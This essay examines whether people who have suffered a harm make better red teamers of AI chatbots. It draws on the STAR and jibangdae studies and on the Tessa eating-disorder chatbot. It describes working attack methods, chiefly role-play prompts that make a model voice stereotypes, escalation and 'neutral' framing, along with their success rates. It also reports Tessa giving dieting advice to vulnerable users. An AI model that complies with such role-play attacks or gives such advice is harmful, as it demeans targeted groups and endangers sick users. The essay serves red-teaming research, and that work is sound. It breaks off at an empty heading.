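# Recruiting people with lived experience of a harm to red team AI systems

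## What red teaming involves and who counts as having lived experience

Red teaming is the practice of deliberately probing an AI system to find inputs that make it produce harmful or otherwise unwanted output. Chatbot testers usually converse with the system, adjusting their prompts in response to its replies and recording failures so that the developer can address them, ideally before the public encounters them. The testers are often the developer's own employees or contractors. Some companies, researchers and public bodies have also begun to recruit people who have suffered the harm being tested for, such as disabled people, survivors of abuse or people targeted by a stereotype, in the hope that they will find failures other testers miss. Such projects are one form of participatory red teaming, which includes members of the public or of affected communities as well as the developer's staff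 and contractors.

The US military coined the term "red teaming" for exercises in which some of its own forces played the enemy. Red stood for the Soviet Union, the enemy during the Cold War. Cybersecurity teams later adopted the term for staged break-ins. People can usually agree on whether a break-in succeeded, but whether a chatbot's reply demeans someone or endangers a particular reader is a matter of judgement. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, doubt that engineers can make that judgement alone. They point to the early social media companies, which relied on their own employees to spot harmful posts and often underestimated the harms that women and minorities faced.

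AI developers recruited red teamers from outside their companies, partly for expertise and partly to outsource the labour. Anthropic enlisted several hundred untrained crowdworkers to make an early chatbot misbehave. OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, and later that year over 2,000 volunteers attacked large language models at the hacking conference DEF CON. Most of these people were generic red teamers, meaning testers recruited without regard to their experience of the harm being tested. OpenAI's experts, for instance, came mainly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the industry's name for work on abuse of its products.

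### From instruction to report

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes one exercise in detail. The researchers recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul. These universities are known by a derogatory word, *jibangdae*, and employers, among others, tend to treat their graduates as inferior. Each participant first had a 20-minute lesson on AI bias, red teaming, and how to record and rate their findings. They then spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT, produce harmful output about *jibangdae*. The researchers supplied optional prompt templates, one of which asks the model to play a bigoted character. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in one district wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. This participant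 had the model play a parent who interviews a *jibangdae* tutor and afterwards disparages the tutor on the phone to a friend.

For each attempt, participants saved the whole conversation, marked the relevant passage, named the stereotype, rated how clearly the reply broke the rule and explained their rating in writing. They then had a break, an interview and a debriefing. The group made 82 attempts and rated 52 as successful, for an attack success rate (the share of attempts judged to have produced a harmful output) of 63%. Participants judged their own attempts, so the figure depends on both their ability to recognise harm and their skill at provoking it.

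In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind had different people attack a chatbot and judge the resulting conversations. Their 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations with it. Software generated the instructions for each conversation from a template that specified which rule to make the model break, how hard to push, what kind of use to imitate and, for hate speech and stereotypes, which demographic group to target. Two other participants then read each transcript, rated on a four-point scale whether the model had broken the rule, and gave their reasons. If their ratings differed by two or more points, an adjudicator read both sets of reasons and added a rating. The rules came from a proprietary content safety policy, so even participants who knew a harm well were working from a list that someone else had written.

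Put side by side, the two studies show that "red teaming" covers four tasks, and that different people can do each of them.

The earliest step in red teaming is deciding what counts as harm. This produces a harm taxonomy, a list of categories that determines which outputs count as failures. A beginner's guide in Indicator, written by the founder of a Google red team, puts "Define your harms" first. Gillespie and colleagues observe that AI companies rarely discuss how they define harms. This omission matters to testers with personal knowledge of a harm, because an output outside the taxonomy does not count as a finding, however bad it looks to them.

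Eliciting failures, the part of red teaming most people picture, means inventing a scenario, writing prompts and continuing to try when the model refuses. Judging outputs, or annotation, means deciding whether a recorded output is harmful, which an annotator can do without ever having used the model. A tester may be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other.

The last step is deciding what to fix. The developer usually makes this decision, and outsiders can seldom see it happen. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues compared six exercises and found no standard procedure for reporting results. The organisers published specific examples of the risky output in only half of the cases. The researchers want every exercise to answer, among other questions, who is in charge of fixing the problems and what holds that person accountable.

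These four tasks do not quite match how practitioners describe red teaming. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and on observation at three public events. It describes the usual sequence as gathering a group of critical thinkers, giving them access to the system, inviting them to elicit bad behaviour, and analysing the evidence to reduce that behaviour. The sequence includes no step for defining bad behaviour, although Singh and colleagues press the question of who gets to define it. They also object that public events confine people to testing systems that companies have already built.

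### Who has lived experience

Lived experience is knowledge a person has from undergoing a harm or condition, rather than from studying or treating it. This definition excludes many people whom organisers describe as having lived experience.

Official definitions are looser. *What is Lived Experience?* (Guerrero Ramirez, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), a guide for the US Department of Health and Human Services, begins with people whom an issue directly affects. It then describes their knowledge as based on their perspective, identities and history, "beyond their professional or educational experience". Including identity in the definition makes it easy to treat membership of a group as if it were experience of a harm. Weidinger and colleagues do this. They call lived experience a form of expertise, but they matched annotators to transcripts by demographic label, assigning transcripts of attacks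 on a group to annotators who belonged to it. This compares in-group testers, who belong to the group a test concerns, with out-group testers, who do not. The comparison is worth studying, but it cannot establish whether any given annotator has experienced the abuse.

Kim and colleagues were stricter. Applicants had to describe times when the *jibangdae* stereotype had upset them or made them uncomfortable, so having attended a regional university was not enough. Even so, two of the 20 people they selected chose "not uncomfortable at all", the lowest point on a four-point scale of discomfort. Perhaps they remembered incidents that had not bothered them much. A screening question makes it more likely that recruits from a group have experienced the harm, but it doesn't guarantee it.

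Professional experts are people who know a harm through training or practice, such as clinicians, advocates, or technicians at a clinic for victims of abuse. Their knowledge differs from a survivor's in kind as well as amount. A clinician may have seen hundreds of cases, while a survivor knows one intimately.

Carers and relatives are harder to classify, since several public bodies count them as having lived experience. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health and social care in England, recruits lay people to its inspections. Its *Experts by Experience* admits both people who have used a service and people who have cared for a user, provided the experience falls within the last eight years. An Australian government glossary, Mentally Healthy Workplaces' *Lived experience*, also includes people who have supported someone with mental ill-health. VMIAC's *The Meaning of ‘Lived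 Experience’*, from an organisation of mental health service users in the state of Victoria, takes the opposite view and warns against conflating lived experience with other forms of marginalisation or distress. The broad rule is sensible for inspecting a care home, because relatives deal with the home too. But red teaming a chatbot usually concerns what happens between the chatbot and its user, which a carer has witnessed rather than experienced. The same is true of advocates, unless they have been through it themselves.

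Some people fit none of these descriptions neatly. A woman who has never been harassed but tests a chatbot for harassment of women is an in-group tester without lived experience of the harm. Her knowledge can still be useful. She may have spent years planning her journeys home around the possibility of harassment, and Kim and colleagues found that their participants built prompts from situations they feared as well as ones they had been through. But a study that counts her as a survivor will mislead its readers about what it tested.

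A therapist who has recovered from an eating disorder has both lived experience and professional knowledge. She meets the definition used here, which concerns what a person knows rather than their job, and the US guide explicitly includes staff with lived experience. But if she spots a dangerous reply, nobody can tell whether she recognised it from her illness or her training, so a comparison of survivors with professionals would have to count her separately or leave her out. The definition also has no equivalent of the CQC's eight-year limit, so it includes someone whose illness ended long before chatbots existed. That person knows the illness but may know little about how people who have it now use chatbots.

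Whether someone counts as having lived experience depends on the harm being tested. Suppose a teenager died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. The teenager's parent has lived experience of the loss, and may have read every message, but has not been the isolated user. In a test of how chatbots treat such users, the parent would bring the knowledge of a close relative. The parent would have the relevant lived experience if the test were of a chatbot that imitates the dead.

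People still in crisis have lived experience by any definition, and their knowledge is the most current, but organisers commonly exclude them for safety reasons. Kim and colleagues turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma and gave them information about counselling. This precaution is hard to fault, but it means that findings about "people with lived experience" mostly describe those who were well enough to take part.

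### The Tessa chatbot

In 2023 a chatbot called Tessa failed publicly, and the episode illustrates all four tasks even though no one had organised a red-teaming exercise. Tessa was meant to help prevent eating disorders. Psychologists designed it, the company Cass (formerly X2AI) ran it, and the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, offered it on its website from February 2022.

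The designers had checked Tessa with some care. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) report in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* that seven team members, a mix of mental health professionals and supervised students, divided up the transcripts each month and flagged whatever seemed wrong, without a fixed rubric. They had about 52,000 user comments to review. At that stage Tessa could send only prewritten replies, and some were badly unsuited to what users had said. When asked when they had felt best about their body, one user answered that it was when they were underweight and could see their bones, and Tessa replied with praise. The team replaced most of the praise with neutral wording. They also advised continuing to review a program after it was finished, because later changes could introduce new problems.

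Cass later added a generative AI feature, in 2022, that let Tessa compose new answers. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the upgrade, but NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said NEDA had never heard of it and would not have agreed to it. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023), the fullest report of the affair, includes both accounts.

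In late May 2023, with NEDA about to close its telephone helpline, Sharon Maxwell tried the chatbot, Tessa. Maxwell had struggled for years with an eating disorder that began in childhood, and she worked as a consultant in the field. She asked how Tessa supported people with eating disorders. The reply included resources on "healthy eating habits", which alarmed her, so she asked for more. Tessa then advised her to lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and maintain a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. This was similar to what Weight Watchers had told her when she was ten. She told Michigan Public that all this "might sound benign to the general listener".

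Maxwell posted her account on Instagram on Monday 29 May. NEDA's vice president for communications, Sarah Chase, commented underneath, "this is a flat out lie". According to The Daily Dot's *‘This robot causes harm’* (2023), Chase asked for screenshots and then, Maxwell says, deleted the comments. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, also tried Tessa. She posed as someone who had gained weight, hated her body and had a therapist who advised against dieting because of her eating disorder, all things she hears from clients. Within about fifteen minutes, Tessa gave her much the same calorie advice. On 30 May, less than a day after receiving Maxwell's screenshots, NEDA took Tessa offline and thanked the community members who had raised the problem.

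Thompson was less gracious afterwards. In VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023), she cited a 600% surge in traffic and "bad actors trying to trick Tessa", and said off-message replies made up 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages, or about 25. Maxwell's opening question was innocent, though some other users may well have been trying to trick Tessa. Rauws, quoted in HuffPost's *The National Eating Disorders Association Disabled Its Chatbot* (2023), distinguished people trying to trick Tessa from those testing it out of concern, thanked the second group, and apologised.

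Maxwell prompted the chatbot with an ordinary question and a follow-up and judged the output on sight, but she did not decide what to fix. Thompson agreed that weight-loss advice was against NEDA's policy, so Maxwell did not have to argue about what counts as harm. She and NEDA disagreed about whether the chatbot had given such advice.

An earlier complaint came in October 2022 from Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorder association. She objected to messages from Tessa that urged users to choose "healthy" snacks over crisps, which she saw as plainly diet culture. Rauws says the line came from the prewritten script, so somebody presumably wrote it without seeing the harm, although the original designers deny that it was theirs. The wording was soon removed. Rauws also mentions a complaint in early 2023 about the generative feature, which he says Cass addressed right away. Both fixes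 removed particular sentences but left in place a feature that could write new ones.

The episode is not proof that people with lived experience find failures that experts miss. Maxwell was both a former patient and a professional in the field, much like the therapist above. Conason reproduced the failure by drawing on what her clients tell her. The seven reviewers did their reading in 2019 and 2020, before Cass added the generative feature, so they could not have found what Maxwell found.

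## The argument that suffering a harm helps a person to find it

If the purpose is to find more failures, the case for recruiting people who have suffered a harm depends on four premises:

1. A tester can recognise some failures only with knowledge that comes from undergoing the harm.
2. Generic red teams lack this knowledge.
3. People who have the knowledge can put it to use in a test.
4. No cheaper or safer source supplies it.

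If all four hold, a developer that wants to catch those failures needs testers with lived experience. If any one does not hold, the argument fails, though the developer may have other reasons to recruit such testers.

The word "only" in the first premise could mean that other people cannot see the failure even after someone explains it, or that they overlook it until someone who knows the harm points it out. The second meaning is far more plausible. Sharon Maxwell saw at once what was wrong with the Tessa chatbot's diet advice, but most people can follow an explanation of why it was dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Once Maxwell has given that explanation, a tester who has never had an eating disorder can look for the same failure, which makes the fourth premise harder to defend.

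### Evidence that would bear on each premise

To test whether some failures are visible mainly to people who have suffered the harm, researchers could show the same transcripts to survivors and other readers and look for replies that only the survivors flag. Because the survivors might be wrong, researchers would also need independent evidence that the flagged replies are harmful, such as other readers changing their minds on hearing the reason, or reports of injury to real users. A stricter test would brief the other readers in advance. If the difference then disappeared, a page of notes could be enough to help people without the experience find these failures.

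Whether a generic red team lacks the knowledge that comes from suffering a harm depends on who is in it. Gillespie and colleagues note that company testers may have little training in the language, culture or history that a harm involves, and that their employers don't reward such expertise. But among several hundred crowdworkers, some have almost certainly had an eating disorder or an abusive partner, even if nobody recruited them for that experience. A confidential survey would show how many, and interviews could then establish whether they use what they know when testing. They might not, because people have good reasons to keep such things out of their work.

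Knowing a harm well does not guarantee that a person can provoke it. To compare survivors fairly with generic red teamers, researchers would have to give both groups the same model, instructions and time, and have somebody else judge the results. They would also need a harm taxonomy broad enough to include what survivors are likely to notice.

The claim that no cheaper or safer source exists needs the most evidence, because it requires ruling out the most alternatives. Researchers would have to compare survivors with professional experts, with generic red teamers whom survivors have briefed, and with a language model told to play a vulnerable user. Red teamers already do some of this role-playing. Gillespie and colleagues give the example of a tester who poses as someone with a history of eating disorders looking for dieting advice, which is close to how the psychologist Alexis Conason reproduced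 Tessa's failure. They doubt that software can fully replace this work, since the judgements are contentious and public standards keep shifting. That is a reason to keep revising the standards, but it doesn't show that only survivors can revise them. To establish which source is safer, the comparison should also count any distress the test causes.

### Standpoint theory

Standpoint theory, which philosophers have long debated, is a more general version of the idea behind the first two premises. It holds that people at the bottom of a social hierarchy can, in some respects, understand it better than people at the top. Sandra Harding's *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1993) traces the theory to Hegel's reflections on master and slave and to the Marxist claim that capitalism looks different from the workers' position. Feminist thinkers adapted these ideas in the 1970s.

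Harding's argument starts from a weakness in ordinary scientific checks. When different researchers repeat an experiment, their results tend to reveal values on which they differ, but not values they all share. Red teaming has the same weakness. In *STAR*, adjudicators saw only transcripts on which the annotators clearly disagreed. If both annotators think a reply harmless for the same mistaken reason, no adjudicator reviews it. A reader with a different history may disagree with them. A developer can accept this reasoning without taking a view on feminism or Marxism.

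Harding takes an example from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Women have traditionally cared for children, the old and the sick, which frees men for abstract work. The better women do this, the less men see it as work. A researcher who starts from women's lives can ask why this labour falls to women and how the arrangement affects the economy or the family. The researcher need not be a woman. Harding points out that Hegel was not a slave, though he analysed the relationship between master and slave from the slave's position. In her view, researchers can draw their questions from marginalised lives but may find the answers elsewhere, often among the people who make policy. She considers this starting point necessary but not sufficient for a more objective account. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, likewise holds that men can achieve feminist standpoints.

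Harding's account therefore supports the premise that generic teams have blind spots, but it weakens the premise that only people who have suffered a harm can find what those teams miss. Outsiders can find it too if they first listen closely to the people concerned and learn their history. A developer who accepted this might pay survivors to write the scenarios and revise the harm taxonomy, then have other people review the harmful output.

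In *Why Standpoint Matters*, Alison Wylie (2003) distinguishes a social location from a standpoint, which critics often confuse. A social location is a person's place in a system of power, and it shapes what the person is likely to experience and understand. A standpoint is a critical awareness of that influence, which people achieve through effort. According to Wylie, everyone in the debate agrees that a viable theory cannot assume that oppressed people automatically know more. Milanovich (2025) defends the same point in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, arguing that a critical standpoint means interpreting marginalised people's beliefs in light of ideological distortion rather than simply accepting them. For example, a graduate of a regional Korean university (*jibangdae*) who has come to believe that such graduates deserve worse jobs may see nothing wrong when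 a chatbot agrees.

Even so, Wylie thinks that location alone can sometimes help. When more women entered archaeology, they began asking neglected questions about gender in the past. Nearly half of those who attended the first "Archaeology of Gender" conference, in 1989, disavowed any affiliation with feminism, but working in a male-dominated field had apparently made some of them notice assumptions that their colleagues took for granted. Red teaming might likewise benefit from recruits who have never reflected much on what happened to them, though Wylie gives no reason to expect this every time.

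Her main illustration is Barbara Neely's novel *Blanche on the Lam*, in which a black domestic worker solves a murder in the rich white household that employs her. The family talk in front of her as if she were not there, so she hears what others do not. She has learned to read employers quickly because her livelihood depends on it, and she can check her suspicions with other workers who know the town's wealthy families. She also has no stake in believing the family's account of itself. A novel cannot prove that such advantages exist, but this one helps to distinguish four of them: access to evidence, practice at spotting patterns, other people to consult, and no stake in a comforting story. A survivor testing an unfamiliar chatbot alone may have the practice and no stake in a comforting story, but lack access to evidence and people to consult.

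Wylie also makes the limits clear. Factory workers may know exactly how managers extract more labour from them without knowing why international capital brought the factory to their town. Similarly, someone who recognises a demeaning reply may not know what in the model's training produced it or how often other users will see it. Wylie concludes that nobody can settle in the abstract which standpoints help with which problems.

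Standpoint theory also suits harms that rank people, such as racial stereotypes and the *jibangdae* label, better than it suits eating disorders. An eating disorder is not a position in a hierarchy, and rich people have eating disorders too. A former patient may still know which sentence in a diet plan a sick reader would fixate on. But that knowledge comes from familiarity with the illness, so Harding's reasons for trusting the view from below do not automatically apply to it.

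### Harms without a name

Some people cannot describe a harm even while they are suffering it. Fürst (2023) recounts the philosopher Miranda Fricker's best-known example, Carmita Wood, who suffered sexual harassment at work before anyone had developed the concept. Wood had trouble making sense of the experience herself and explaining it to others. Fricker calls this hermeneutical injustice, in which a gap in a society's shared concepts puts someone at an unfair disadvantage in understanding their own experience. The phrase "sexual harassment" emerged when people planning a public meeting about such behaviour needed a name for it.

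Wood's case both supports and weakens the argument. A harm taxonomy can list only harms that somebody has named, so a generic team working through the list will miss the rest. But Wood would also have found nothing to tick on a form that listed named harms. She might have found a model's reply disturbing without being able to say why, and a developer might well have discarded her report. Letting testers talk to each other before they fill in forms could help. In another of Fricker's cases, Wendy Sanford realised during a 45-minute group discussion in the late 1960s that what she and her husband had blamed on her was largely what people now call postnatal depression.

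Once a harm has a name, people who have never suffered it can learn to recognise it. Lived experience may therefore matter most for finding harms that are new or poorly described, and the advantage it gives may shrink as testers write down what they find.

### The precedent of AIDS activism

*The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how American AIDS activists, both patients and their allies, influenced the design of drug trials in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Researchers wanted "clean" data, so they often excluded people who had taken other medicines or whose test results fell outside a set range. Terry Sutton, who feared going blind from an infection, could not join a trial because he had already taken another drug for it. Shortly before his death, he said his roommate was putting off treatment to stay eligible for a better trial.

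Activists pointed out that such rules defeated their own purpose, because desperate people lied to get into trials or broke the rules once they were in, which made the data messier. Patients were well placed to know this because they and their friends were deciding whether to lie.

Activists had to study a great deal to turn that knowledge into influence. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing the scientific and bureaucratic words he needed to understand. The list grew into a 50-page glossary for fellow activists. Brenda Lein took home a stack of papers about a foot high and read it around ten times before it made sense. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that Harrington's first lecture to researchers contained errors Richman would have punished in a medical student, but he came to regard Harrington as an important contributor. Activists eventually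 won broader entry criteria, more diverse trial populations and permission for participants to take other medicines. Some became voting members of the committees that oversaw AIDS drug research at the National Institutes of Health.

This history supports the claims that experts can miss what affected people know and that affected people can put that knowledge to use. It gives less support to the claim that nobody else could have supplied the knowledge. Epstein stresses that activists often took sides in disputes that professionals had already begun. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a professor of medicine at Yale, had contrasted "fastidious" trials with "pragmatic" ones that accept the messiness of ordinary practice. The activists added considerable pressure and first-hand knowledge of how trial participants behaved.

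That pressure is one reason to be cautious about the comparison. Demonstrations at two federal agencies each drew more than 1,000 people, and researchers needed patients to enrol in trials and follow the rules. A red teamer hired for an afternoon has no such leverage, and no time to compile a glossary. Gaining expertise also changed the activists. Some came to favour stricter trials, and others accused them of losing touch with the people they claimed to represent. If a developer calls on the same few survivors for every test, they could gradually adopt its view of what counts as a failure.

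### Three objections

In *Standpoint Theory*, Wylie and Sismondo identify essentialism as a standard criticism of the theory: it seems to assume that everyone in an oppressed group shares some essential nature. Recruiting "a survivor" to supply "the survivor's view" is open to the same criticism. Harding replies that there is no typical woman's life, and that different women's lives conflict in important ways. Defining lived experience by what someone has undergone, rather than by group membership, also avoids the cruder forms of essentialism. But Harding's reply also limits what a small exercise can show. A person who has recovered from anorexia and one who has recovered from binge eating may look for quite different responses from the model, so testing with one or two recruits can reveal a failure but cannot show that the model is safe for everyone with an eating disorder.

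Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò, in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, accepts the basic claims of standpoint theory but objects to how people apply them. A journalist offered to give him a story because she did not know what it was like to be black. Táíwò is black, but he was a professor and had not grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind. He writes that if he had, they probably would not have been on the phone. He argues that the processes that bring people into influential rooms also make them unlike those left outside, so deferring to whoever is present gives a group's most advantaged members control over its agenda.

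Red-teaming exercises select in the same way. Recruits need free time, a suitable device and some contact with the organisers, and organisers often turn away those in the worst distress. But the four premises require only that recruits find things, which other people can then check. Táíwò's own alternative also works this way. After Flint, Michigan, changed its water supply in 2014, residents reported discoloured, foul-smelling tap water while officials insisted it was safe. Residents then worked with scientists, distributed sampling kits and helped expose the contamination. Táíwò writes that they needed the lead out of their water and did not need anyone to understand how being poisoned felt.

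Checking is harder with a chatbot, because no laboratory test measures contempt. If other people could not recognise a failure even after hearing an explanation, the developer would have to take the survivor's word, which is the deference that Táíwò criticises. On the weaker reading of the first premise, however, a reviewer who missed the failure can still assess the survivor's reasons. Developers should therefore ask testers to explain their findings and give those explanations to someone who can overrule a first impression.

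The remaining objection is that suffering may damage judgement. Táíwò calls pain "a poor teacher" and describes suffering as short-sighted and self-absorbed. He allows that oppression can build understanding, particularly when people work at it together deliberately, but he would bet that it destroys more often than it builds. A survivor might see danger in a harmless reply, or might have stopped noticing an insult she has heard all her life.

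Wylie's work suggests part of an answer. She argues that a neutral observer is neither necessary nor sufficient for objective knowledge, and that people with a stake in a question sometimes test assumptions more rigorously. Generic red teamers also have assumptions. How much a distorted judgement matters depends on the task. A reviewer loses only a few minutes to a false alarm when the task is eliciting failures, but false alarms in annotation can become training data and make a chatbot refuse to discuss food with anybody. Researchers could measure the problem by mixing harmless replies into the transcripts and counting how often survivors and others flag them.

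### The argument from legitimacy

People who bear a risk may deserve a say in it even if they are no better than anyone else at detecting it. This argument from legitimacy does not depend on any of the four premises, whereas the argument about detection treats people with lived experience as experts of an unusual kind. *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, by Collins and Evans, begins with the underlying choice between seeking political legitimacy by referring technical decisions to the widest democratic process and relying on the best expert advice.

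The AIDS activists combined a moral argument with a scientific one. They demanded that trials admit women, drug users and ethnic minorities because everyone deserved a fair chance at experimental treatment, and also because results from middle-class white men might not hold for others. Epstein regards this combination as one of their most effective tactics. It worked because both arguments supported the same reform, which will not always be the case.

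A government agency that plans to use a chatbot to advise people claiming disability benefits might test it with experienced caseworkers and, separately, with claimants. If the caseworkers find every failure that the claimants find, and a few more, the argument about detection fails, because the agency could get the same knowledge more easily from caseworkers. But claimants will still lose their income if the chatbot misleads them, and most have no other agency to turn to. They therefore have a strong claim to help decide which errors are tolerable and whether the agency should use the chatbot at all.

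The agency might instead recruit a woman who once lost benefits in another country because an official told her to submit a new claim when she should have appealed. She quickly notices the chatbot giving the same advice, which the caseworkers had thought was helpful. She deserves pay and credit for the finding, but because she will never depend on this agency, she has no particular right to decide what it does next.

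The two arguments also support different arrangements. A developer interested only in detection can choose the most productive testers, stop when they find nothing new, and replace them if software does the job as well. A developer seeking legitimacy has to give the people it consults influence over what counts as harm and what to fix, however good the software becomes. It also needs some reason to think that these people speak for others who bear the risk. One AIDS activist, looking back, told Epstein, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists." A few testers who answered a developer's advertisement would have an even weaker claim to represent everyone its chatbot might harm.

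## Whether people with lived experience are better at eliciting failures

Knowing a harm does not guarantee skill at provoking it. Google DeepMind's *STAR* experiment comes closest to a controlled test of whether that knowledge helps. Participants tried to make a chatbot demean either their own demographic group or someone else's, and the two sets of attackers did about equally well. But the study was too small to rule out an advantage for either, and it matched people by race and gender without asking about their experiences. There seems to be no newer direct comparison.

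### The STAR comparison

Weidinger and colleagues suspected that people know the insults and stereotypes aimed at their own group better than outsiders do, and would therefore write attacks closer to those of real bigots. They assigned half of the attacks on each group to its members and half to other people. The groups were races, genders or combinations of the two, such as Asian women. The study collected 8,360 conversations, but this comparison used only those with attacks aimed at a demographic group.

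In-group attackers made the model break some rule in 41% of their conversations, against 35% for out-group attackers. When only the assigned rule counted, the out-group did better, with 29% against 26%. Neither gap was statistically significant at the conventional threshold of p < 0.05. If the two groups were equally good, a gap at least as large would occur 10% of the time for any rule break (p = 0.10) and 30% of the time for the assigned rule (p = 0.30).

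The lack of statistically significant gaps in STAR does not show that in-group and other attackers were equally good. Working back from the p-values gives a rough 95% confidence interval for each gap, which is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. For any rule break, the interval runs from in-group attackers being 1 percentage point worse to 13 points better. For the assigned rule, it runs from 9 points worse to 3 points better. STAR therefore cannot rule out a 13-point advantage, which would matter a good deal to a developer.

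Suppose that in-group attackers really do succeed 41% of the time and out-group attackers 35%. The usual approximation for the number of conversations, n, that each side needs for an 80% chance of a significant result is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.41 × 0.59 + 0.35 × 0.65) ÷ (0.41 − 0.35)²

The 1.96 comes from the 0.05 threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call the study's power. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by luck, and the divisor is the square of the gap. The result is 7.84 × 0.4694 ÷ 0.0036, or roughly 1,020 conversations per side. Because the formula squares the gap, smaller differences take many more conversations to confirm, and the three-point difference on the assigned rule would need about 3,470 per side.

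Weidinger and colleagues do not report the size of the two groups, but their p-values imply roughly 350 to 480 conversations in each. Rounding makes this estimate imprecise. A study of about that size would detect a true six-point gap less than half the time.

The formula also assumes that conversations are independent, but an inventive tester will succeed repeatedly. If each tester supplied five conversations, and results from the same tester had a correlation of 0.1, the requirement would rise by 40%, to about 1,430 conversations per side.

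Individual skill varies a great deal. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's early exercise, in which 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks. About 50 people made 80% of them, and some workers were far more effective than others. If a small comparison happened to include two or three highly effective attackers on one side, researchers could mistake their talent for an effect of lived experience. Anthropic collected the data anonymously, so the researchers could not check whether the best attackers shared a background.

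### Matching, scripts and scoring

STAR's definition of in-group was a problem that more conversations would not have fixed. A white man attacking the model's treatment of white men counted as in-group, as did a black woman attacking its treatment of black women. If only people who have often faced a stereotype have an advantage, averaging them with people who have not would hide much of that advantage. About a third of participants reported anxiety and about a fifth reported a physical or sensory disability, but the researchers never matched testers to targets on either basis.

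The scripted instructions may also have hidden an advantage of lived experience. They named the rule to break and the group to target, which gave out-group testers some of the guidance that lived experience might otherwise have supplied. Testers still chose the topic and the wording, where personal knowledge could help. But Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that such instructions may hamper specialised experts, and suggest offering them to those experts as inspiration instead.

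It is also unclear whose judgements produced the success rates. Annotators rated only whether the chatbot had broken the assigned rule. After each conversation, the red teamers recorded whether it had broken that rule or any other, so the 41% and 35% figures are probably based at least partly on their opinions. If so, the six-point gap might mean that in-group red teamers noticed more harm, not that they provoked more. That would fit the study's finding that in-group annotators judged more replies harmful.

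Even a perfectly scored success rate would not show how many kinds of failure a tester found, because it counts repeats. A tester who gets the same insult out of a model in 40 of 100 attempts has twice the success rate of a colleague who succeeds in 20 but finds eight kinds of failure. The developer still learns more from the colleague. Weidinger and colleagues do not report whether in-group and out-group attackers found different kinds of failure.

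### Scenarios from remembered discrimination

Kim and colleagues studied *jibangdae* students and graduates, screening for experience of a harm and giving testers more freedom. Participants judged 52 of the 82 attempts successful. Another 16 were counted as unsuccessful and 14 as too ambiguous to call. The success rate is 63%, but it rises to 76% if the ambiguous cases are excluded and to 80% if they are counted as successes. Many of the ambiguous cases were replies that mixed harmful and safe material, or conversations in which the tester had more or less asked for the stereotype outright.

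Interviews show that participants built their attacks from incidents they had been through, heard about or dreaded, adding invented details to make a scene such as a job interview, a family meal or a blind date. They often had the model play the person doing the belittling. One participant used role-play in five of eight attempts, changing the character each time. When a reply brought back a familiar discomfort, participants took it as a sign to press further in that direction. One man said that follow-up questions occurred to him because he understood the situation from the inside.

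On 17 occasions, participants identified a prejudice that the model had added to a scene unprompted. In the private tutor's scenario, for example, the model had the parent remark on the tutor's shabby appearance and lack of confidence. A developer learns more from findings like this than from a model repeating an insult on request.

Participants also had to learn technique. Most struggled at first but improved quickly after getting their first harmful reply. Most kept the researchers' prompt templates open while they worked, and one read academic papers on jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules). Fourteen of the 20 wanted more than the 45 minutes they had.

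The templates make it hard to credit the results to lived experience alone. The most popular one, which has the model play a bigoted character, was used in 37 attempts and succeeded in 26. Ganguli and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff had discovered years earlier, through informal testing, that role-play worked on one of their models, and that the crowdworkers' released attacks did not include it. So this method came from people familiar with models, and the Korean participants drew on their memories for the material. Among the other approaches, asking the model to report what society thinks, as if neutrally, succeeded in 7 of 16 attempts, and describing a specific discriminatory scene succeeded in 9 of 11. Pushing a conversation to become harsher worked all nine times, but a tester would normally escalate only once the model had started to comply.

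One participant told Kim and colleagues that people who had not experienced the stereotype could not ask the deeper questions. She may be right, but the study had no comparison group of outsiders given the same lesson and templates. For some scenes, an outsider might have better information. The tutor was guessing at how parents talked about people like him, while a graduate of a prestigious university might have heard those conversations. Targets of a stereotype know how it feels and what people say to their faces, but they often have to guess what people say when they are absent.

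Participants judged whether their own attacks succeeded, which also makes the results harder to interpret. Those who were more sensitive to bias recorded more successful attacks, with a correlation of 0.49. They may attack more skilfully, but they may also be quicker to call a reply harmful, which would produce the same correlation even if everyone's attacks were equally good.

Other exercises show that an attack's measured success depends heavily on who or what judges it. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate 1,000 of the crowdworkers' attacks again. Agreement between the reviewers and the original attackers was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, though it rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to yes or no. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight automated scoring methods from earlier papers to identical model outputs and also got different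 success rates. In one comparison, two methods ranked two models in opposite order of vulnerability, while human ratings showed little difference between the models.

The Korean participants' 63% success rate and the roughly 35% that Anthropic's crowdworkers reported for themselves don't show that lived experience nearly doubles success, because the models, harms, judges and instructions all differed.

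### How instructions steer testers

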